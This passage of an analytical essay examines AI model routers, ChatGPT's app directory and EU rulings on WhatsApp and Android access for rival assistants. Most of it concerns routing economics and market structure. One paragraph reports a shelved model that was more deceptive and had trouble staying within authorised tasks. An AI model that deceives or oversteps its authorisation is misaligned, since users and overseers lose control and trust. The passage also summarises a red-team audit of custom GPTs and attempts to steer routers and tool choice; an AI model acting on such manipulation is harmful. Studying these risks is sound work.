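The companies that host the code have more power to stop a harmful server. In Li and Gao's study, 99% of the servers in the four catalogues were on GitHub, so GitHub could break a server's link in every catalogue by deleting its repository. Other copies might still survive. Glama decided to back up every open-source MCP project after about 3% of the repositories it listed disappeared (*Backing up the MCP ecosystem*, 2025). Copies already on users' computers would also keep working, because MCP has no equivalent of the certificate that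 Apple can revoke to stop an app from opening.

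## Model routers: choosing which model answers a request

MCP catalogues help a model find tools. Before that, a model router chooses which model handles the request. Companies use routers because good models cost far more than small ones, and many requests don't need a good model.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for a top model, and $0.20 and $1.20 for a small one. At these prices, a request with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs 1.5 cents on the top model, 25 times the 0.06 cents it costs on the small one.

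### Predicted gain against cost

Before either model has answered, the router predicts how good each answer would be. Elbakoury and colleagues show that the cheapest way to reach a given average quality is to send a request to the top model when

(*q*₂ − *q*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁) ≥ *k*,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the predicted quality of the small and the top model, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs, and *k* is a cutoff that depends on the quality target. If the difference in cost is the same for every request, the rule becomes a threshold on the predicted gain in quality. A lower quality target means a higher threshold.

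Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests of four kinds, all at the prices above. The percentages, which are invented, show how often each model gives a good answer.

| Kind of request | Number | Small model | Top model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions and rewriting | 600 | 97% | 98% | 1 point |
| Everyday advice | 250 | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| Problems with several steps | 100 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
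| Hard mathematics and code | 50 | 30% | 80% | 50 points |

With a threshold of 5 points, the router keeps only the simple questions on the small model and sends everything else to the top model. Raising the threshold to 15 points keeps the everyday advice on the small model too.

| Rule | Requests sent to the top model | Total cost | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the top model | 1,000 | $15.00 | 953 |
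| Threshold of 5 points | 400 | $6.36 | 947 |
| Threshold of 15 points | 150 | $2.76 | 932 |
| Always use the small model | 0 | $0.60 | 887 |

The lower threshold saves more than half the cost of using the top model for every request and loses only six good answers. Tests on real models have found similar tradeoffs. In *LLMRank* (2025), one router setting gave 1.8% lower quality than a version of GPT-4 at nearly a twelfth of the cost, though those models are now old.

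The rule depends on how much an upgrade would improve the answer, not on whether the small model is good enough. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of two equally common kinds of request. The top model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the other. A router that upgrades anything below 0.80 would pay for the first upgrade and miss the second, which would improve quality 19 times as much.

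Savings also depend on whether the router can tell requests apart. Suppose the small model is right 90% of the time and the top model 99%, but the router can't tell which requests need the top model. To reach 98% accuracy on average, it must send about 89% of requests to the top model, which cuts the cost by only about a tenth.

Some systems try the small model first instead of predicting which model a request needs, and pass the request to the large model if the answer fails a check. At the prices above, this cascade saves money if the check accepts more than 4% of the small model's answers, ignoring the cost of the check. But the check may accept wrong answers. For example, a program can easily confirm that the account number on an invoice has the right format, but a number in that format may still be wrong.

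The same methods can choose among agents. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a router that first looks for a specialised agent suited to the request. If it finds none, it picks a general model by weighing predicted performance against cost.

### Who sets the threshold

In research systems such as *IPR* (2025) and *Meta-Router* (2025), the user decides how much quality to give up for a lower cost, but in a consumer assistant the operator usually decides. Users pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the operator bears the cost of each answer and keeps any savings.

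In the example, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 points cuts the operator's cost by 57%. A service with a billion such requests a day would save $3.6 million a day. Good answers fall only from 947 to 932 per 1,000, so someone who sends ten requests a day gets about one more bad answer a week, on top of the three or four they already got. They would struggle to attribute it to the router, because they never see what the other model would have written.

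All 15 of the lost answers, however, are in everyday advice, where the number of bad answers doubles from 15 to 30. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a more extreme case, where a cheap model is right 99% of the time but fails on every question about one kind of drug interaction. An operator that checked only the average would think the router was working well. The researchers suggest setting a minimum quality for each group of users or type of question, although the operator then has to decide which groups or types to measure.

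*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this conflict of interest mathematically. A provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. Users who get a bad answer can try again or give up. If both models are worth the wait, the provider prefers the one that costs less per solved task, while the user prefers the one with less delay per solved task.

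The best model for the provider can differ from the best model for the user. Suppose the standard model costs the provider 1 cent per attempt, takes 10 seconds and succeeds half the time, while the reasoning model costs 4 cents, takes 15 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. Counting retries, the standard model solves a task for an average of 2 cents in 20 seconds, and the reasoning model for 4.4 cents in about 17 seconds. The provider chooses the standard model because it costs less, even though the user would be better off with the faster reasoning model.

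Mahmood also finds that if a user who gives up costs the provider less than solving the task would, the provider can save money by deliberately slowing its models until users leave. This result is theoretical, and Mahmood does not show that any company does this. Mahmood also assumes that users know how the provider routes requests, but real routing rules are usually hidden. The proposed remedies include letting users choose the model, guarantees from providers, and users' readiness to cancel.

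### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI brought model routing to a mass audience with GPT-5 in August 2025. Until then, ChatGPT users had chosen from a confusing menu of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as the solution, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on measured correctness, which responses people prefer, and when users switch models themselves. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handle the remaining requests.

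The router broke down for much of the first day, and Altman said GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025)). Many users were also upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they liked. Quartz reported that they started a petition and that OpenAI restored the model by the evening after the launch.

In a post about the changes, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to adjust the router's "decision boundary" and to show more clearly which model was answering. ChatGPT soon offered Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. According to The Decoder, users could also hover over a button to see which model had answered.

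When the router stopped working altogether, users could tell that the answers were worse, but they learned the cause only when Altman explained it. A small change in the threshold would be much harder to detect, even with the model's name displayed, because the name doesn't show whether another model would have answered better.

Besides cutting costs, the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by *WIRED*. Reasoning models are expensive to run, so this shift must have added to OpenAI's costs. It also made people wait longer, and fewer used ChatGPT each day.

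On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, to reasoning models, so they had to ask for one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting, but the fall in daily use gave OpenAI another reason. People who prefer quick answers may have benefited, while those with hard questions who didn't know about the setting were probably worse off.

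By late October 2026, most ChatGPT users chose how much the model should think instead of leaving it to a router. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for paying users that runs from Instant to Extra High on the GPT-6 Sol model. Some plans also have a separate Pro level that uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, and can select "Think" for harder questions. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT think longer automatically.

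ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, for instance, it moves them to an older model with a medium level of thinking. The default matters more now that there is less routing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) calls the Instant model the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people", and most of them probably never change the setting.

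### Routing for safety

A router can also take account of how much harm a bad answer would do. Elbakoury and colleagues note that operators often send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model under a fixed rule, even when the questions look easy.

OpenAI announced a similar rule for mental health in September 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI said these models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

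People who had chosen GPT-4o soon noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Many users objected that OpenAI had overridden their choice without telling them when it happened. Some also complained that ordinary emotional messages triggered the switch.

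In October OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as the reasoning model did, and more quickly. Later that month it reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about mental health. That figure measures the improvement in the model, not the router's accuracy. In its announcements, OpenAI did not report how often the router missed people in distress or diverted other people by mistake.

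Wrong diversions could easily outnumber correct ones, because few conversations are about a crisis. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 15 in 10,000, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would divert about 14 people correctly and 100 by mistake for every 10,000 users. These mistakes may be acceptable when the other model is equally good, since a mistaken switch then does little harm. They would be much harder to justify if the detector ended the conversation.

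OpenAI has also routed requests to a less capable model for safety. From February 2026, its systems could pass a request from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 if they suspected it was part of a cyberattack. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect legitimate security work and let security professionals apply for verified access. Rerouting reduces the help an attacker gets only by the difference in capability between the two models, and the attacker can still use another company's model.

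In a similar case, Anthropic had let the user decide whether to switch models. When its filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons interrupted a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the user could continue with the less capable Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it had cut the filters' false alarms tenfold since first describing them. A user who is interrupted knows it and can complain, which is difficult after a silent switch.

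OpenAI says that it may refuse some high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 or check them further, and that these safeguards occasionally affect legitimate requests.

### Model shares on OpenRouter

ChatGPT's router chooses only among OpenAI's own models, so no outside supplier depends on it. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers use hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. Switching models takes little more than changing a name in the code. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when developers buy credit, much less than Apple's traditional 30% App Store commission, and developers can bypass OpenRouter by buying directly from most model companies.

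Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage on OpenRouter through 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had been released as of February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took customers from both after it released a cheap coding model in August.

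An operator would find it hard to keep customers for an inferior model in such a market. But some of the turnover was customers moving to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took users almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly affected other companies' models. Individual uses can also be highly concentrated. For translation, the study's concentration index was close to 8,000, on a scale where 10,000 means one supplier has the whole market. For programming, health and marketing, it was between 3,000 and 5,000, comparable to a market with two or three equal suppliers.

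Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they had only about a quarter of usage by December. Several companies often host the same open model, and price had a clearer effect on the choice between these hosts. When a host cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by about 11%. Some of that increase came from OpenRouter, which can choose the host automatically, partly by price. A host's sales therefore depend on OpenRouter's rules as well as on customers' preferences.

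OpenRouter's customers are unusual in that they are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent usage. They can test a new model on their own tasks and compare what each model costs. By contrast, someone using ChatGPT pays a flat fee or nothing, has past conversations stored there, and rarely runs the same question through several models. OpenRouter also handled just under 1% of the market for running AI models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

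Even among businesses, many customers stay with one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using more than one model in a given month on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. The researchers concluded that companies were mainly trying out alternatives. Azure offered a limited range of models at the time, and two of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

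### Tuning models to the tests

*RerouteGuard* (2026) shows that the wording of a request can mislead a router. When a router chooses among models from several companies, those companies can also affect its choice by influencing the evidence it uses to predict quality.

Benchmarks are the most obvious target. Demirer and colleagues warn that training data may include test questions or similar material. A supplier can also train a model for the kinds of question in well-known tests. In the earlier example, suppose this training raises the small model's measured reliability on problems with several steps to 80%, while its true rate stays at 70%. The predicted gain from the top model falls from 20 points to 10. A router with a threshold of 15 points then keeps all 100 of these problems on the small model, and users get 20 fewer good answers. The operator also spends less, so it has less reason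 to look for the error.

Some routers learn from comparisons between answers instead. Guo and colleagues trained theirs partly on an AI judge's verdicts, and they describe others trained on people's votes. A supplier can tune a model to whatever the judge or the voters like, such as a friendly tone. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, customised for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. That version reached second place, while the one Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

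A router that compares only list prices can also pick the more expensive model. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a model's price per token can differ greatly from its cost per request, because some models write much longer answers. A supplier that halves its price per token but triples the length of its answers charges 50% more per request.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by measuring the full cost of each request and testing models on private questions drawn from its own traffic. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for suppliers to prepare for them, but it also prevents suppliers from checking whether the operator scored their models fairly. This matters most when the operator sells a competing model.

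## ChatGPT's app directory: an assistant that recommends other companies' software

ChatGPT also recommends other companies' software. Unlike its model router's choices, these recommendations can win or lose customers for outside suppliers. OpenAI has launched four versions of a store inside ChatGPT since 2023. People browsed a catalogue in the first version, whereas in the latest ChatGPT can suggest an app during a conversation even if the user was not looking for one.

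### From custom GPTs to plug-ins

| Date | What OpenAI launched | How people reach the software |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2024 | Custom GPTs and the GPT Store | Browsing or searching the store |
| October 2025 | Apps from seven partner companies | Naming an app, or accepting ChatGPT's suggestion |
| December 2025 | A directory open to other developers | Browsing, searching or naming an app, with suggestions as an experiment |
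| September 2026 | Plug-in extensions, wider suggestions and a Marketplace for businesses | All of these, plus panels inside ChatGPT |

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, sometimes with files to consult and connections to outside services. Any paying user could make one without writing code and list it in the GPT Store. The store resembled a market of narrow agents, though every agent in it ran on OpenAI's models.

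The apps that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in October 2025 were other companies' products. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) lists the first partners as Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow. An app can show a map or a playlist inside the chat and let existing customers log in. Apps use the MCP standard, and OpenAI made its toolkit open source, so a developer can offer the same app in any other assistant that adopts the standard. OpenAI's Nick Turley hoped ChatGPT would become a "sort of operating system", according to Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025).

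Developers now distribute apps as plug-ins, which can contain skills and MCP connections. Extensions introduced in September 2026 let developers add interactive panels that people use while chatting. OpenAI also launched Dots, agents that keep working on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: AI Agents at the App Store Gates* that ChatGPT will now suggest an app when it recognises that one could help, and the user can connect the app without leaving the conversation.

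### One suggestion instead of a list

Someone who searches a directory for property apps sees several, in an order the operator controls, and picks one. When ChatGPT suggests an app, it has to infer what the person wants, judge whether an app would help more than an ordinary answer, and choose which app to name. In OpenAI's example, someone talking about buying a home gets a suggestion to use Zillow. The user can accept or decline, but may never learn which other property apps were available.

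Small differences in score matter much more when ChatGPT suggests only the best match instead of showing a list. Suppose two property apps score 0.81 and 0.80 for a request (invented figures). In a list, they would appear next to each other and might share the customers. With only one suggestion, the first app would be chosen every time. A hidden bonus of 0.02 for the second app would reverse the result, and neither the user nor the losing developer would notice anything odd. Amazon's Buy Box steers sales in a similar way, but only after the shopper has chosen a product.

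OpenAI said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) that it was experimenting with suggesting apps based on the context of the conversation, patterns of app use, and the user's preferences. Counting app use could entrench early leaders, as counting downloads can on ClawHub. Using personal preferences makes outside audits harder, since two people who type the same request may see different apps.

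Suggestions can also help a small supplier. Few people will search a directory for a product they have never heard of, but ChatGPT could mention it when they need it.

### The published rules

A developer must verify their identity, upload the plug-in and fix any problems that automated checks find. The plug-in then goes to review, and the developer chooses a publication date after approval. OpenAI's portal also scans the plug-in's MCP server and validates its tool descriptions, according to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*.

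The submission guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK*, as they stood in April 2026, set conditions on content, data and commerce:

- Apps must do something that ChatGPT's "core conversational capabilities" do not already offer, and must suit users aged 13 and over.
- They may not copy other products, impersonate anyone or carry advertisements.
- They may not collect passwords, payment card data, health records or government identity numbers.
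- They may sell physical goods, normally through the developer's own website, but not subscriptions or other digital products.

A "fair play" rule covers the text that ChatGPT reads when it chooses an app. Developers may not write descriptions that disparage rivals, try to make the model prefer one app over another, or ask ChatGPT to use the app more widely than its purpose justifies. They also may not give tools names such as "best" or "pick_me".

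The guidelines contain only one sentence on ranking, under which apps with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for better placement in the directory or for suggestions in conversation. The guidelines don't explain how OpenAI measures and weighs these qualities, or how ChatGPT chooses between two apps that do the same job. A developer whose app ChatGPT never suggests can't tell whether the cause is the app's description, the product itself or OpenAI's preferences.

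In these guidelines and its two 2025 announcements, OpenAI does not offer suggestions for sale, but it also does not promise that payments and partnerships have no influence on what ChatGPT suggests. Partnership mattered in October 2025, because only OpenAI's chosen partners had apps for ChatGPT to suggest. Since September 2026 OpenAI has also had commercial ties with the companies in its Marketplace. There is no public evidence that these ties affect suggestions, but OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to check.

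### An audit of custom GPTs

OpenAI also reviewed custom GPTs before listing them, using automated and human checks. To find out how well this worked, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which relate to OpenAI's bans on romantic companionship, privacy violations and academic dishonesty. They collected 821 GPTs and were able to test 782.

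GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that might lead each GPT to break a rule, tailoring them to the GPT's title and description. One request was for a tool to monitor someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o then judged each response against a detailed version of OpenAI's policy. The researchers counted a GPT as in breach if any of its responses broke the rules.

By that standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs, or 58.7%, were in breach. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. The researchers looked for GPTs in areas where they expected trouble, so these rates do not describe the whole store.

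Some of the GPTs may have been innocent. In the researchers' validation test, the AI judge agreed with a human on 39 of 40 responses. That sample is too small to establish a false-positive rate, and errors add up over five responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable responses, it would flag about 12% of the GPTs that had broken no rule:

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12.

The actual rate was probably lower, at least for cybersecurity, where the judge flagged only 7.4% of GPTs in total.

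The definition of a breach might explain part of the 98% rate, but false positives cannot explain it. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", while the researchers counted any romantic role-play. A GPT that gave dating advice could therefore fail by agreeing to a single role-play request. Other GPTs presented themselves as romantic partners and almost certainly broke OpenAI's rule.

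Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same requests to GPT-4 without the custom instructions, which they could do for 688 of the GPTs. Of these, 382 had broken a rule, and GPT-4 broke the same rule in 348 of those cases (91%). Removing a GPT that writes students' essays does little good if ChatGPT will write them too. For most of these breaches, OpenAI would have achieved more by changing the model than by policing the store.

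When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI asked them to submit a public form for each GPT, which they considered impractical. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. The audit cost $10.06 in AI model fees, just over a cent per GPT, so OpenAI could easily afford to run such tests repeatedly. It could not have relied on users to find the GPTs that broke the rules, because a GPT's popularity had almost no relation to whether it complied.

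Privacy checks also missed many problems. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 of their connections to outside services. Nearly half of the connections collected at least five kinds of data, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected.

### Checks on apps and plug-ins

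Plug-ins can do more harm than most custom GPTs because they can act in a user's accounts. OpenAI therefore requires developers to label whether each tool only reads information, changes or deletes something, or affects systems outside ChatGPT. ChatGPT can use these labels to ask for confirmation before a risky action. OpenAI evidently checks the labels, since wrong or missing ones are a common reason for rejection. Nothing checked the lists of permitted tools on ClawHub. Users can also disconnect an app, which immediately ends its access.

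A plug-in's working parts stay on the developer's server, so they can change after OpenAI reviews it. OpenAI says that after publication, ChatGPT picks up changes to that server automatically, and that eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Developers have to upload the plug-in again to add skills or change its listing. But a developer could change what a tool does with people's data without changing its description, and a check of descriptions would not detect this. Apple has had the same problem with apps that changed after review.

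The review does not cover every connection to ChatGPT either. For private use or use within one organisation, OpenAI tells developers to connect their own MCP server instead of submitting a plug-in.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the new directory like the one of custom GPTs, so the share of harmful plug-ins that OpenAI's review catches is unknown.

The September 2026 launch came amid growing concern about safety, according to Digital Journal's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). A day earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Reuters cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but the same kind of failure would be more serious in an agent with access to someone's email, files and thousands of apps. Reviewing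 each app separately cannot prevent an agent from misusing an app that works as described.

Early versions of Dots also had more ordinary faults. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, tested one for several days before launch and often had problems with permissions and lost messages. He found it useful but too unreliable to recommend yet.

### Why suppliers can hold back

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That figure measures the audience OpenAI can offer suppliers, not how many people use apps in ChatGPT or what share of any supplier's customers come through those apps.

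Evidence from the first six months suggests the share is small. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) described a "sluggish start" in March, based on interviews with app makers. ChatGPT had more than 300 apps by then, but they were hard to find, and the partner companies had limited what their apps could do.

Airbnb did not join in October 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said at the time that the system was not quite ready. He has since said he told Sam Altman that a real app store would need a full developer kit and an operating system, because ChatGPT could not otherwise reproduce what Airbnb's app does. Chesky is a close friend of Altman, so hostility is an unlikely explanation. In September 2026 Airbnb added AI search to its own app instead.

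Airbnb could wait because people already go to it directly, and it handles over $100 billion a year. It also controls the listings and accounts that an assistant would need to make a booking. Other well-known companies have similar advantages. They can offer a basic app in ChatGPT, keep their best functions for their own sites, and put the same basic app in rival assistants. Companies probably also hold back because customers who get used to starting in ChatGPT are easier for OpenAI to send to a competitor.

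Most suppliers of MCP tools are small companies with many close substitutes, so they have much less bargaining power. They also have more to gain from being listed in the directory, because their names aren't well known enough to bring people to their own sites.

OpenAI is now giving suppliers more reasons to join. "Sign in with ChatGPT" lets subscribers use their ChatGPT AI allowance in 16 partners' products, including Notion and the coding agent Devin. This saves customers from paying for AI twice, but a supplier that depends on it could lose its login system and its customers' AI allowance if OpenAI ended the arrangement.

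The Marketplace may have a stronger effect on business software. It opened with more than 30 partners, including Adobe, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and eligible customers can pay with part of the money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. Consider a hypothetical company that has committed $1 million but expects to use only $900,000. A $50,000 program from a Marketplace partner would cost it nothing extra, while an equally good one from an unlisted supplier would cost the full $50,000. Admission to the Marketplace could therefore decide a sale even if the rankings were unbiased.

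OpenAI also competes with some of its suppliers. In September it launched its own tools for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper describes as replacements for products such as Google Docs and Notion. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to suggest its own document editor over Notion, just as Google had a reason to favor its own comparison shopping service. The rule that apps must add something to ChatGPT's basic abilities could also become a problem, because OpenAI decides what those abilities include and keeps expanding them.

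### What Apple and Google still control

OpenAI announced no system for billing or sharing revenue in September 2026. Parekh concludes that OpenAI has built most of an app store without "the cash register". Apple and Google can take a commission on digital sales inside apps, while OpenAI's April rules did not allow apps to sell digital goods. For now, suppliers pay no commission, and OpenAI has no commission to tempt it to suggest the apps that earn it the most. This could change, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring other ways for developers to earn money.

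Apple and Google also control the phones on which many people use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT app has to follow their stores' rules, and their operating systems determine how much it can work with other apps on the phone. If OpenAI sold digital goods through its iPhone app, Apple might well claim a commission. Chesky thinks a proper platform for agents is "really up to Apple or Google, or somebody" to build.

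OpenAI has tried to work with Apple and is also developing its own phone. 張 (2026) reports in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* that the partnership has gone badly. OpenAI had expected billions of dollars a year in subscriptions from it. When this did not happen, OpenAI asked an outside law firm to consider its options, including a formal notice that Apple had broken their contract. ChatGPT has over a billion users but may still depend on Apple, which can route requests elsewhere.

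### Copies, misleading listings and advice for sale

The GPT Store attracted copies and misleading listings soon after it opened. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) lists copyright infringement, academic fraud and leaks of sensitive data among the store's widespread problems. Some makers claimed their GPTs could free ChatGPT from its safety rules. Rodriguez and colleagues found romantic GPTs that gave users links to similar chatbots on other sites, so their makers were using the store as free advertising.

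OpenAI's identity checks and its ban on copycats should make such listings rarer among plug-ins. Suppliers still have a reason to adjust their descriptions, and several companies now sell them advice or tools. Alpic's *How to publish your MCP app on ChatGPT* says that a listing puts an app in front of users "inside the conversation". Gend's *Submit Apps to ChatGPT* lists benefits including higher engagement and faster adoption. MarTech's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT into an app platform* said that marketers could reach 800 million people, but that was the total number of ChatGPT users, not the number who would see a given app.

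These are sales arguments and predictions, not measurements. A listing only makes an app eligible for suggestions. Some of the advice is more modest and probably more useful. For example, Drio's *10 Things OpenAI Doesn't Tell You About Submitting a ChatGPT App* covers the right screenshot width and an undocumented step for verifying a web domain. These tips help a developer pass review, but they do not affect what ChatGPT recommends.

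In the experiments described earlier, edits to tools' descriptions strongly influenced which tools models chose. No published experiment appears to have tested this on ChatGPT's app suggestions, which also draw on usage and preferences, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

OpenAI's fair-play rule prohibits the crudest of these edits, and a simple scan could catch many of them. The rule does not stop developers from filling an accurate description with phrases customers are likely to use. Much of this is harmless because it helps ChatGPT recognise what an app does, but it rewards developers for writing good descriptions as well as for making good apps.

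Developers could manipulate usage figures too. If using an app leads ChatGPT to suggest it more often, developers could pay people to use their apps, as some have on Google Play. OpenAI threatens to remove anyone who tries to "game the system". It may also have better evidence than a phone store does, because it can often tell from the conversation whether an app solved the user's problem. Faking thousands of convincing conversations would cost a developer more than faking thousands of downloads.

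## WhatsApp and Android: regulators and access for rival assistants

ChatGPT can choose which outside apps to suggest, but OpenAI in turn depends on the companies that run phones and messaging apps, and some of those companies have their own assistants. In 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp and ordered Google to give rival assistants the same functions on Android phones as its own assistant, Gemini.

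### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

The WhatsApp Business API lets a company's software exchange messages with people on WhatsApp. An airline might use it to answer questions about flights. AI companies also used it to offer chatbots, so people could message ChatGPT within WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had done so.

In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar AI providers from the WhatsApp interface when AI was the primary service on offer, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. The new terms still let an airline answer its customers with an AI model, but they did not let OpenAI offer ChatGPT. The ban applied to existing chatbots from January 2026. It shut out ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot and left Meta AI as the only chatbot in WhatsApp, according to Thurrott's *EU Commission Orders Meta to Restore Free Access to Rival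 AI Chatbots*. The dispute also involves smaller companies, including The Interaction Company, which makes the assistant Poke, according to the Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*.

Meta said it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers, and that chatbots were straining its systems. It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp. That is plausible for ChatGPT, which most people use through its own app or website, but less so for a new assistant that few people have heard of, because it is much easier to persuade someone to send a message than to install an app.

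### The fee and the Commission's order

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority became the first in Europe to order Meta to suspend the new terms. The suspension applied in Italy while the authority investigated. The Commission had opened its own investigation on December 4, covering the rest of the European Economic Area.

Such investigations often take years, and a small AI company could go out of business in the meantime. The Commission can therefore impose interim measures, but only in urgent cases where competition is at risk of "serious and irreparable damage" (Kirkwood, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*, 2026). It must also find that, at first sight, the company has broken competition law. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose such measures (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim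 measures*, 2026).

In March Meta let rival chatbots return to WhatsApp if they paid. Businesses could previously reply for free to people who wrote to them. A fee for each reply would hardly matter to an airline that answers a customer twice a year, but it adds up quickly for a chatbot. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per reply, a person who got 20 replies a day would cost the chatbot's owner €30 a month, more than many people pay for an AI subscription.

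On April 15 the Commission found that the fee appeared to have the same practical effect as the ban, and it extended its case to Italy, PPC Land reported. Apple's commission on outside payments had a similar effect.

On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore within five working days the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free replies. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

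Meta said it would appeal, and called the decision "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". It has a point about cost, since OpenAI can easily afford to pay for the traffic it creates, but Meta was willing to carry those replies free until it decided to exclude the chatbots. The Commission has since published its full decision, in which it rejects Meta's arguments about technical strain, the need for access and the fee, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation continues and has no deadline.

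### The Android functions that Gemini uses

On Android, Gemini can order a user's usual dinner by opening a food delivery app, picking the dish and entering the address while the user does something else. Assistants that people install themselves cannot do this, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices.

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to features that Android controls. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify what this means for AI assistants. It published draft measures in April and a binding decision on July 16. The Commission cannot impose fines in this procedure because it is telling a company how to comply, not accusing it of breaking the law (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability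 on Android*, 2026).

The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate first.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation** | | |
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Start by voice, even with the screen off | No |
| **Context** | | |
| Data that apps store on the phone | Search across several apps at once | Yes |
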